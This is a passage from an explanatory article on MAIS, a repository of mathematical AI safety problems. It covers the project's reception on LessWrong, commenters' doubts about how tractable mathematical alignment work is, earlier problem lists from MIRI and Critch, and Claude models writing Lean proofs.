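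The gap had been in print since 2019, so Sol's discovery is good evidence that the audit could catch mathematical errors. It is weaker evidence that the audit could identify which problems matter for safety, because a proof can't settle that question. The survey had an anonymous referee and several expert readers, but Levine doesn't describe a separate human review of the repository's problems.

### Reception

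Levine announced MAIS in a thread on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. The thread, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, opened with a mathematician's warning that leading colleagues were joining AI companies without having considered whether AI might destroy humanity. Levine described MAIS as a work in progress and asked for feedback. In the one direct reply, someone who remembered his work on chip-firing, a topic in combinatorics, was glad the project existed but didn't assess the problems.

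Other comments in the thread were more sceptical of mathematical work on alignment, though they didn't mention MAIS. One commenter thought that many of the field's problems were "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable", and another, a working mathematician, agreed. The first commenter's examples of ill-defined topics were older ones, such as decision theory and how to reason about an agent that is part of the world it acts on. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to MAIS, whose problems specify the network or proof system, or ask the solver to choose one, and usually suggest a first case. The criticism about tractability is more relevant. The commenter argued that programs are so varied that theorems about them are usually out of reach, and that progress comes where there is enough structure. FairBot has a lot of structure, and Duclaux and colleagues were able to prove a result about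 it, but their nine unsettled pairings show that the problems soon become hard again.

A commenter, TsviBT, doubted that it's feasible to direct people to the parts of alignment that matter. TsviBT thinks that even three times as much alignment research as the past two decades produced would not come close to a solution. This objection would apply to MAIS even if every problem in it were precise and solvable. Levine doesn't claim otherwise, and calls mathematics one part of a larger conversation. He writes that until there is a sound science of AI, the safest path may be not to build superhuman systems.

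Others have made similar attempts. A commenter recalled that around 2012 to 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, tried to divide alignment into appealing problems for mathematicians, and later mostly gave up on solving its technical agenda in time. Another asked whether that strategy had ever produced useful work or won anyone over. Critch wrote his own list, *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), for people who like building theories. Its first problem was to define "logical control", so readers had to find the right concept before they could prove anything. Most MAIS problems are easier to begin because they start from existing definitions.

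That may also make them easier for AI. Claude models wrote most of the Lean code for Duclaux and colleagues, who designed the definitions and the statements to prove. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a project proposal on the funding website Manifund, argues that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. If so, newcomers may contribute most where the right definition is still missing, as in MAIS-07.

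It is unclear whether anyone has solved any of the problems from MAIS-02 to MAIS-08. The AI Safety Formalization Atlas, a collection of Lean proofs maintained by Mario Brčić, includes verdicts on submitted solutions.
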